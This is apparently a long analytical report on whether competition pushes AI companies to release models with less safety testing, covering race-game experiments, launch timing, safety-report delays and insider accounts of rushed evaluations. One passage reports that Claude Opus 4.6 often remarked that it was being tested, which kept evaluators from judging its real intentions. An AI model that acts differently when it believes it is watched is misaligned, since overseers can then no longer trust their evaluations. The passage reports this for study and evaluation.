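(In every row except the second, the figures for the opponent's choice apply when the player's own last choice was Safe, and the figures for position apply when both players last chose Safe.)

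A negative number in the last column means that leaders choose Unsafe less and trailing players choose it more. The effect is significant at p < 0.05 only in the last row, and only barely. On that estimate, a player who trails by one step has a 57% chance of choosing Unsafe instead of 50%. After choosing Unsafe themselves, trailing players were, if anything, slightly less likely than leaders to choose it again.

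The title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is therefore stronger than the data support. A title about players responding to an opponent's Unsafe choice with one of their own would be more accurate, though "drives" would still be too strong. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations are not causal effects, because each choice depends on everything both players did before it. Round two would give a cleaner test than all later rounds pooled, because players were matched at random, so an opponent's first choice cannot be a reaction to theirs.

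The data still don't rule out a real effect of falling behind, which the rules of the game may hide. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. People who like choosing Unsafe therefore tend to be in the lead, which makes leaders look reckless and could cancel out a tendency for trailing players to take more risks. Experimenters would have to give some players a random head start to separate the effect of falling behind from players' existing preference for Unsafe.

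Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, although this result is not statistically significant in the fullest model. All these factors together explain little of the variation in people's choices.

### A model of imitation

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model to explain the results. In this kind of model, a population of simulated players spreads successful strategies by copying one another. Each simulated player follows one of four rules:

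- always choose Safe,
- always choose Unsafe,
- start with Safe, then copy the opponent's last choice,
- start with Unsafe, then copy the opponent's last choice.

From time to time, a simulated player compares its earnings with another's and adopts the other's rule with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), where x is how many more points the other's rule earns and β sets how strongly earnings affect the choice. Players also sometimes switch to a rule at random.

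With β = 2, nearly everyone adopts whichever rule earns more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this version of the model in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Their reconstruction predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. At the same risk levels, real players chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time.

The version that best fits the data has β = 0.01 and a 5% chance of switching at random. At this β, a player who meets someone earning 50 points more has a 62% chance of adopting that person's rule, compared with 50% if both earned the same. The model reproduces the fairly flat human results largely because its simulated players barely respond to earnings. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people follow these four rules, though copying an opponent's last choice is common in other repeated games too.

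### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers from the first experiment, compared how 340 people and seven AI models played the game. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each model played against copies of itself, which gave 60 records of play per model.

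Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk:

| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
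| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded to the maximum risk even more sharply than the Gemini models did. It chose Unsafe almost every time when that risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

Individual people varied much more than repeated runs of any one model. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar records of play and found eleven common patterns in the first five rounds. All eleven appeared among the people, while three covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's records and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but over half of its records matched none of the eleven patterns.

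The researchers also trained programs to predict each group's next choice. For people, the opponent's last choice accounted for 48% of the weight in the prediction, which agrees with the earlier regression. The share was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the players.

Pham and colleagues told models that the company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. This short description in the prompt affected the models' choices more than most features of the game did. Changing it from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because nobody told the human players how bold to be.

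It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about updating the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. Larger models may do better, but the researchers did not check. Qwen's share of Unsafe choices also varied from zero to about a third when the story around the game changed but the rules stayed the same.

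Races with three to five players used only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These figures cannot isolate the effect of adding a competitor, because the earnings also change with the number of players. For example, when everyone chooses Unsafe, each player earns 2 points a round in a two-player race but 1.33 in a three-player race.

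In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described a bold executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues think this reversal may have occurred simply because frequent Unsafe choices put a player in the lead. The study is a useful warning against using AI models as stand-ins for people in this game, but it provides very little evidence about the executives who set release dates.

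### Who takes risks in other contests

Economists have studied risk-taking in contests for much longer, and some of that work gives better evidence on how people act when they fall behind. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) describes a laboratory contest in which two people each chose between a safe strategy and a risky one. Their choices depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tended to succeed or fail together. The second factor matters because a leader can protect the lead by taking the same gamble as the opponent if both gambles turn out the same way. The gambles of AI companies that adopt similar techniques may be linked like this.

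Professionals may respond to rank even when it doesn't affect their pay. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports on investment decisions made by 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they could see a ranking, and also when pay depended on rank. Students responded only when pay depended on rank. In a later experiment with 330 professionals and 864 students, described in *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019), publicly announcing winners or losers made little further difference to the professionals, because those who were behind were already taking more risk. If AI executives are like these professionals, a public table of benchmark scores could add to release pressure even when few sales depend on it.

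Weightlifting provides evidence from competitors who have far more at stake than a small cash prize. Athletes announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can measure the risk they choose separately from the result. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 athletes at major championships between 1990 and 2006. Athletes announced heavier weights as their rank fell from first to sixth. A lifter in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than the same lifter would have in first, which is half the usual increase between attempts. The extra risk shrank below sixth place and disappeared by about eighteenth.

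Taking a risk can help a competitor catch the leaders if it is just behind them, but probably not if it is far behind. This suggests that pressure to release would be strongest on companies close behind the leaders. It would also explain why trailing competitors might not take more risks in some contests.

Soccer provides a counterexample. *Leading effect vs risk taking in dynamic tournaments* examined professional ties played over two games, in which chance decides which team has the advantage first, and found that teams that were behind took hardly any extra risk. A later version of the study, *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments*, also found no support for the theory that competitors with nothing to lose gamble at the end.

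### From players to companies

Every human player in the AI race had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk, so their experiment can't show whether competition made people choose Unsafe more often. Even someone playing alone would have had a reason to choose Unsafe, because it pays more in every round. A version with no opponent, or with a prize that did not depend on finishing first, would test the effect of competition more directly.

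The game also differs from reality in who bears the risk. In the game, a setback hurts only the winner, and the loser's Unsafe choices can't cause one. In reality, a company that finishes second usually still releases its model, and the public bears part of the harm if that model is dangerous. Companies may therefore have less reason to be careful than the players did. But they can also lose customers and a reputation worth far more than £2, which could make them more careful.

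The players also saw every choice their opponent made. A company can see when a rival launches but seldom which tests the rival skipped, so it may respond to what it imagines the rival has done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, visible choices should make restraint easier. The players still chose Unsafe more than half the time, perhaps because a one-round head start could win the whole prize.

Each player decided alone and had two minutes per round. No board could ask for a delay, and players could not talk to each other or promise to choose Safe. No controlled experiment on an AI race appears to have added an overseer, a pledge or communication between players. Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring and commitments among the extensions they would like to see. The closest thing to such an experiment is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which people play companies and governments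 and can negotiate. Its facilitators have published lessons from 43 games, but did not compare games with and without negotiation under otherwise equal conditions.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) gives some theoretical reason to expect pledges to help. In its evolutionary model, developers can promise to take precautions before the race starts. Others can see who refuses and respond to them, and developers who break a promise face punishment. More developers then take precautions when they are worth having, while those who openly decline to promise can develop as they like without punishment. The paper also cites experiments in which commitments made people more cooperative, though those experiments did not involve an AI race.

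Researchers could test oversight by adding a third participant to the existing game. This overseer could change an Unsafe choice to a Safe one, and would be paid only if neither company suffered a setback. Comparing races in which the players could dismiss the overseer with races in which they could not would show whether the overseer's independence mattered.

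## What launch dates and safety reports show

The players in these experiments were not running AI companies. Launch dates, benchmark scores and safety reports come from the companies themselves, but the dates and rivals were not randomly assigned, and most of what happens before a launch is private.

### Launches that fell close together

Rival developers have repeatedly launched models within days or weeks of each other, often when something else could also explain the timing:

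| Date | Launches | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o (13 May); new Gemini models at Google's I/O conference (14 May) | Google had announced the conference date well in advance |
| 5–7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss (5 August); GPT-5 (7 August) | OpenAI had postponed gpt-oss in July to run more safety tests |
| 18–24 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November); GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November); Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) | The American Thanksgiving holiday fell on 27 November |
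| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6; GPT-5.3-Codex | Both companies were competing for programmers |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5; GPT-5.6 | SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed its shares in June |
| 1–3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September); Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September); GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards |
| 9–18 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November); Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon (10, 12 and 18 November); Alibaba's Qwen4-Max (16 November); GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) | Anthropic was about to meet investors before listing its shares |

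The dates for the last cluster come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for software developers based on the companies' announcements. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), published on Google's website, confirms Carbon's date.

Journalists often describe such launches as replies to one another. TecAdmin wrote that OpenAI "answered" with GPT-6.2, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* presented Fable 5.2 as a response to Google's Argon and Carbon models. Yet Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 a day before Carbon's general release. Google had first given Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders on 28 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). Which company went first therefore depends on whether that limited release, 12 days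 before Fable 5.2, counts as a launch. Researchers studying which company responds to which have to choose a rule for dating launches before looking at the results.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 eight days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. Eight days is far too little time to train a frontier model, so if OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, it must have adjusted the release date of a model that was already close to ready. It might have brought the date forward by cutting tests or by finishing its launch materials sooner.

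### How many coincidences to expect

Some launches would fall close together even if companies ignored each other's schedules. If the industry released 40 models a year on random dates, there would be 780 pairs of launches (40 × 39 / 2), each with a 1 in 52 chance of falling in the same week. On average, 15 pairs would share a week. About 21 of the 40 launches would share a week with another, and about 24 weeks would have no launch. If companies launched only on the year's 260 or so working days, about three pairs would fall on the same day.

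Some of these pairs are launches by the same company. If five companies launch eight models each, 640 of the 780 pairs are between rivals, and about 12 of those would fall in the same week by chance. Companies also avoid holidays. If they all avoid the same 12 weeks, the expected number of same-week pairs among all 40 launches rises from 15 to 19.5.

Larger clusters are harder to judge because their rarity depends on which launches count as major. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released major models between 9 and 17 November 2026. If each company launched four major models a year at random times, launches from all three would fall within eight days of each other about once in 11 years. If each launched eight, this would happen about seven times in 10 years. The November cluster is therefore remarkable only if cheaper models such as Hydrogen and Sol are excluded.

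Release dates can cluster too tightly for chance even when developers aren't racing. Gulf News' *Anthropic cuts prices as Fable, Mythos 5.2 go live* reported that Fable 5.2 came out on the eve of Anthropic's roadshow, the meetings where a company presents itself to investors before listing. Anthropic may have chosen the date for those investors, regardless of what Google was doing. Delays can also create clusters. OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the same day as Claude Opus 4.1 because OpenAI had postponed it for safety tests, so it would be wrong to count that pair as a sign of hurry.

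### A date that moved

A launch date that changed because of a rival is better evidence of competitive pressure than a cluster of launch dates. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence because a chief executive named the rival and said he would respond. But he didn't say which releases he meant or how far he would move them. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January. Altman had said two weeks earlier that it would ship in about two weeks, so that launch seems to have kept to its earlier schedule.

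TechCrunch reported a smaller change on 5 February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had both planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. This is good evidence of rivalry but not of reduced testing, because it doesn't identify any tests that staff dropped.

A company can also launch a model sooner by moving more people onto it, without dropping any tests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025 after declaring an internal "code red". According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 148*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo called the resources that the code red freed up "helpful".

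Without internal records, researchers could test whether a company responds to a rival's launches by comparing how often it launches in the ten days after them with how often it launches in the ten days before. A conference or holiday would tend to produce launches in both periods, while a response to a surprise launch can only come afterwards. But companies can also respond in advance to a launch they expect. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o the day before a Google event whose date was public, and in this test that launch would count as evidence against a response.

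### How quickly the lead changes

Companies should feel more pressure to release models if they lose the lead quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the lead with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score because individual benchmarks usually stop distinguishing the best models within one to three years. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, reporting on Epoch's July 2026 analysis, GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

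The EU's code of practice suggests giving outside testers 20 business days, or four weeks. If a model would otherwise lead the index for seven weeks and its rivals' release dates are fixed, delaying its release by four weeks for testing removes more than half of its time at the top. The developer loses less if internal work would have filled those weeks anyway, or if customers care little about which model leads.

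The record can also change when a company beats its own model. Globaia, which makes scientific visualisations, used Epoch's data and counted 12 times that the record passed from one developer to another. Its count starts earlier and ends later than Epoch's, which found 17 changes in total. If both counts treat models in the same way, at least five of those 17 changes happened when a company beat its own model. Such changes may reflect ordinary product planning more than a threat from a rival.

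Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, measured how long each developer takes to improve on its own best benchmark scores. They needed a realistic interval for the simulation of the AI model market that makes up most of their paper. Using Epoch's benchmark records for 2023 to 2026, they listed the dates on which each developer beat its previous best score on each benchmark and averaged the gaps between those dates. They left out four benchmarks that receive constant minor submissions or updates, and on three others they ignored results from after the best models had mastered them.

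| Developer | Benchmarks | Median gap (months) | Mean gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| xAI | 8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Google | 17 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Meta | 9 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

These gaps show no consistent relationship to who controls each company. Musk controls xAI and Zuckerberg controls Meta, but xAI improved its scores faster than Google while Meta was the slowest of the five. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have outside bodies with a say over their boards, had the shortest median gaps. But xAI and Meta appear on about half as many benchmarks as the others, and the developers also differ in wealth and strategy. The gaps measure how often a developer improved its scores, not how long it tested each model. Because Dave and colleagues pool several years of data, their figures cannot show whether the pace has increased.

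### What investors respond to

If share prices jump when companies release models, executives have another reason to launch early. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studied American share prices from March 2024 to March 2026, when Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI made 29 major releases and other developers made 36.

The study used records from OpenRouter, a service through which customers use more than 400 AI models, to measure weekly growth in use. It then estimated how each company's share price had moved with that growth over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market. It sorted the companies into five groups by this estimate and compared the group with the most positive relationship to AI use with the group with the most negative.

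The first group's shares returned 1.7% more than the second group's over the five trading days after a release by one of the five leading developers. Adjusting for six standard factors in share returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had a weaker effect.

Investors therefore seem to treat a leading developer's release as news about the wider economy. But the study doesn't measure whether they reward the developer itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in this period, and the companies whose shares had the strongest positive link to AI use included AppLovin, an advertising software firm, and Expedia, a travel company. Borri and colleagues also don't compare early launches with late ones, or well-tested models with poorly tested ones.

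The timing is also hard to interpret. The gap between the two groups began to open before the release date, perhaps because investors had heard rumours or because companies launched while AI shares were already rising. The paper's chart follows prices over a 16-day window for each release, from five trading days before to ten after. Without overlap, the windows for the 29 leading releases would fill 464 of the roughly 540 trading days in the study. Launches also cluster, so many windows overlap and the same price movement can count towards several releases.

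A launch that goes wrong can also lower a developer's share price. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% on 8 February 2023, after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot Google had announced two days earlier to compete with ChatGPT. A better study of investors' reactions would track a listed developer's shares after its own launches and after its rivals'. SpaceX's listing has made this possible for xAI, although the rocket and satellite businesses also affect SpaceX's share price.

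### Safety reports that came late

Safety reports carry dates too, and several have appeared well after the model or product they describe:

| Model or product | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024, 87 days later |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025, 23 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, 22 days later |
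| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None; OpenAI said that it was not a frontier model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | System card at launch; separate sabotage report by 10 February |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | At launch, with later corrections |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | At launch |

xAI also launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report.

Gemini 2.5 Pro attracted the most criticism because it was among the best models in the world when Google released it. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety but had not yet published a model card because it considered the release experimental. The card it published in April did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's own safety policy. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a transparency commitment it made at an international summit in Seoul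 in 2024.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new one. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far they involved outside evaluators. Developers no longer seem able to justify a late report by calling a public release experimental. But the law excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a company may be able to run a limited preview before its report is ready.

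A safety report can be published on time and still be poor. *AI Roundup 146* relays one analyst's complaint that Google withheld key information from its safety report for Gemini 3 or made it hard to understand. The California law also sets no minimum number of days for testing, so a company can comply by promptly publishing a report on a few hurried tests.

### Why a late report doesn't mean short testing

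The gap between a model's launch and its safety report depends on when the company finished writing the report, got it approved and chose to publish it. If Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro is right, the company ran its safety tests before launch and only the report was late. A company could test one model for two months and publish the report three weeks after launch, then test another for five days and publish on launch day. Ranking the two models by publication delay would wrongly suggest that the second was tested for longer.

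Staged releases complicate the measure further. OpenAI released the text version of GPT-4o in May 2024 but held back the new voice mode, which needed different tests. According to the model's system card, more than 100 outside testers worked on it from early March to late June, so their work continued for over a month after the first launch. The 87-day delay counted from that launch therefore includes time OpenAI spent testing features the public did not yet have. Similarly, OpenAI published the deep research card when it extended the tool from its most expensive subscription to cheaper ones.

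A late safety report is still a warning sign, because a company that didn't have time to write up its tests may not have had time to finish them either. Confirming that requires information about the testing itself.

### How long outside testers had

Outside testers have sometimes published how much access they had before a release. METR reported that it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 about a week before the model's release in February 2025. It had about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini that April. METR called this "a relatively short time" and expected that the models would have scored higher with more work to bring out their abilities. Charnock and colleagues similarly estimate about a week of access for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

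The testing of Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of the limit on short testing windows that Charnock and colleagues describe. According to the model's system card, Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's real intentions without designing new experiments. It expected this to take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment.

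Anthropic launched the model on the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, but no public evidence shows that competition caused the missing assessment. Anthropic may have scheduled a short window for Apollo from the start, rather than shortening a longer one because of OpenAI.

None of these testing windows reached 20 business days, but there are too few to show a trend. They also aren't directly comparable, since some testers had the final model and others an earlier version. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work for GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, but those months included the company's own work as well as outside testing.

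Information from late 2026 is patchy. Hindustan Times reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested Fable 5.2 before release, but the names alone don't show how long each had or which version it received. Google previewed Gemini 4 Carbon with cybersecurity professionals for two weeks, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. It had also tested "/swarm", a feature that lets many AI agents share a task, internally for five weeks. That is longer than most outside testers get with a whole model, though Google's staff may have spent much of the time checking whether the feature worked.

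Developers could settle most of these questions with a few lines in each system card listing when each tester received access, which version they tested, and when the tests ended. Researchers could then check whether testing periods get shorter after a rival's launch.

### What a causal estimate looks like

Researchers in other fields have come closer to measuring how time pressure affects quality. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied scientists who race to work out the structures of proteins. Whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit, but hurrying can make the structure less accurate. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records when scientists collected their data, when they submitted the structure, and how it scores on several objective measures of quality.

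Because Hill and Stein couldn't assign competition at random either, they used what scientists knew about each protein at the start to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The most promising proteins drew more competitors, and scientists finished those structures faster and to a lower standard.

Hill and Stein also looked at groups with less reason to race, to check whether promising proteins might simply be harder to study. Funders had set up these groups to determine and share many protein structures, and their scientists depended less on publishing first. In these groups, a protein's promise was less strongly linked to speed and poor quality. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, it should have affected both kinds of scientist about equally. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the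 archive opened in 1971.

Repeating this study for AI would require an objective measure of how well a company had tested each model, and a comparison group of developers that build similar models without racing. No agreed measure exists. Non-profit laboratories have less reason to race, but their models are well behind the frontier and need fewer tests for dangerous capabilities. The incentives also differ, because a scientist usually publishes a structure once, while an AI company can correct some faults after release and may lose customers over those it misses.

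Deadlines offer a second comparison. In 1992, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines on its decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times:

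| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

For example, if manufacturers withdrew 2% of the other drugs, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean they withdrew about 10% of those approved just before a deadline. The intervals are wide because few drugs had such problems. FDA staff challenged the study's data in the same journal, although Carpenter and other co-authors found a similar pattern in a larger analysis in 2012. Reviewers may also take longest on difficult applications, which would then pile up near the deadline, and some of the extra problems would come from the drugs themselves rather than the deadline.

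The FDA had no competitor, so the study measures the effect of a deadline, not competition. The agency also has powers that AI evaluators lack, since a company can't sell a new drug without FDA approval. But reviewers who were independent of the drug companies may still have made worse decisions when they had little time left. A safety committee that can block an AI release could have the same problem if managers set the launch date first and then give the committee a week to object.

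## What staff, testers and surveyed experts say about testing time

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's leaders did set a launch date first and leave a week for tests, according to people involved. Insiders like these can describe things that never reach a system card, such as which tests staff rushed and who objected. But most of them speak anonymously, and OpenAI has answered some of their charges. Three of the company's releases show how far the accounts agree:

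| Release | Public record | Unnamed sources | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | System card in August; OpenAI held back the voice mode | Staff had to squeeze new safety tests into one week to meet a fixed date | A week was enough, though the timing was tight |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | System card on launch day; METR had about three weeks of access | Some testers had only days | Automated tests save time |
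| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | System card on launch day, a month after GPT-5.1 came out | OpenAI had first planned to launch later in December | The model had been in development for many months |

### A week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy under which it tests models for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. Three unnamed people told The Washington Post, for an article published in July 2024, that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a May launch date. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

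The party is weaker evidence than it seems, because staff expected the model to pass and a company can book a party and still postpone a launch. The invitation mainly suggests that managers thought the model was unlikely to fail. It would also have made a postponement more embarrassing.

Replying for OpenAI, an unnamed member of the team that ran the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them, but agreed that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". He said that in April he had warned company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team then held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand ready, at a cost of hundreds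 of thousands of dollars.

The fallback plan was a real safeguard because it let the team report an alarming result without forcing the company to cancel the launch, which should have made such a result easier to act on. But it gave no protection against a danger that a week of testing failed to find. The team had also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the results, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

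Both sides agree that the tests took a week and that this was uncomfortably short, but they disagree about whether the short schedule made the tests worse. Held said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future. In the system card it published that August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other three categories. Its policy allowed it to release a model with those ratings. The week may therefore have been enough for this model, but OpenAI could not have known that when it set the date.

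The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* presents the voice mode's late release as another sign of haste, because many users had expected it at launch. The delay also suggests that OpenAI was willing to hold back an advertised feature while testers worked on it.

The Post's sources did not explain why OpenAI's leaders had chosen May. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's conference, which suggests that the conference may have influenced the date, but none of the sources mentioned Google. Their accounts are good evidence that a fixed date left less time for testing, but they offer no evidence that a rival determined that date.

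Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February, three months before GPT-4o came out, so if he is right, staff had also rushed safety work on earlier products.

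### Days for o3

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate the company's models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Other outlets soon repeated the claim, including Semafor (*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025) and City AM (*OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). They all relied on the Financial Times, so their articles do not make the claim more certain.

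One of the eight was testing o3 at the time. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes this person as saying that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and that the new approach was "reckless". The tester thought OpenAI wanted the model out faster because demand for it had grown. The Decoder reported a different reason from other sources, who said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. That is an unusually direct claim that rivals led a company to shorten its tests. But testers know much more about how many days they had than about the reasons, since executives set the launch dates, seldom with outside testers present.

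GPT-4's testers had six months, and someone familiar with the testing said they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. If o3 had a capability that was equally hard to find, testers with a few days would probably have missed it.

OpenAI responded that it had automated many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a fair reason for testing faster for dangers that OpenAI already knew about, but it helps much less with working out what to ask, which GPT-4's testers also had to do. OpenAI may have learned from the first months of testing GPT-4 where to look in later models. That would justify some reduction in testing time, but hardly a cut from months to days for a model with new abilities.

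METR had about three weeks with o3, so the "days" in the report can't describe every tester's experience. Both accounts could be true if testers had different amounts of time, or if some had an early version for weeks and a nearly final one for days. The Financial Times' sources did complain that OpenAI tested earlier versions, and a former technical employee called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical.

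OpenAI is also accused of not fully keeping a commitment to test customised versions of its models. This means training a model further on specialist material, for example in biology, to find out how dangerous it could become in skilled hands. According to the Financial Times, the company had done this only with older and less capable models. The Decoder looked at the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released in January 2025, and found such a result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such training and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. In its published reply, it did not claim to have run the missing tests. Of all the charges about o3, this one relies least on anonymous sources, because anyone can read the safety report.

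City AM also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. California's reporting law has partly changed that since January 2026.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) describes the memo, based on a report in The Information, a technology news site. Altman called this a critical time for ChatGPT and moved resources towards improving the product. He told staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations.

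On 5 December, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the planned release of GPT-5.2 from later in the month to about 9 December because of competition. The model came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters not to see it as a direct response to Gemini 3 Pro (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular".

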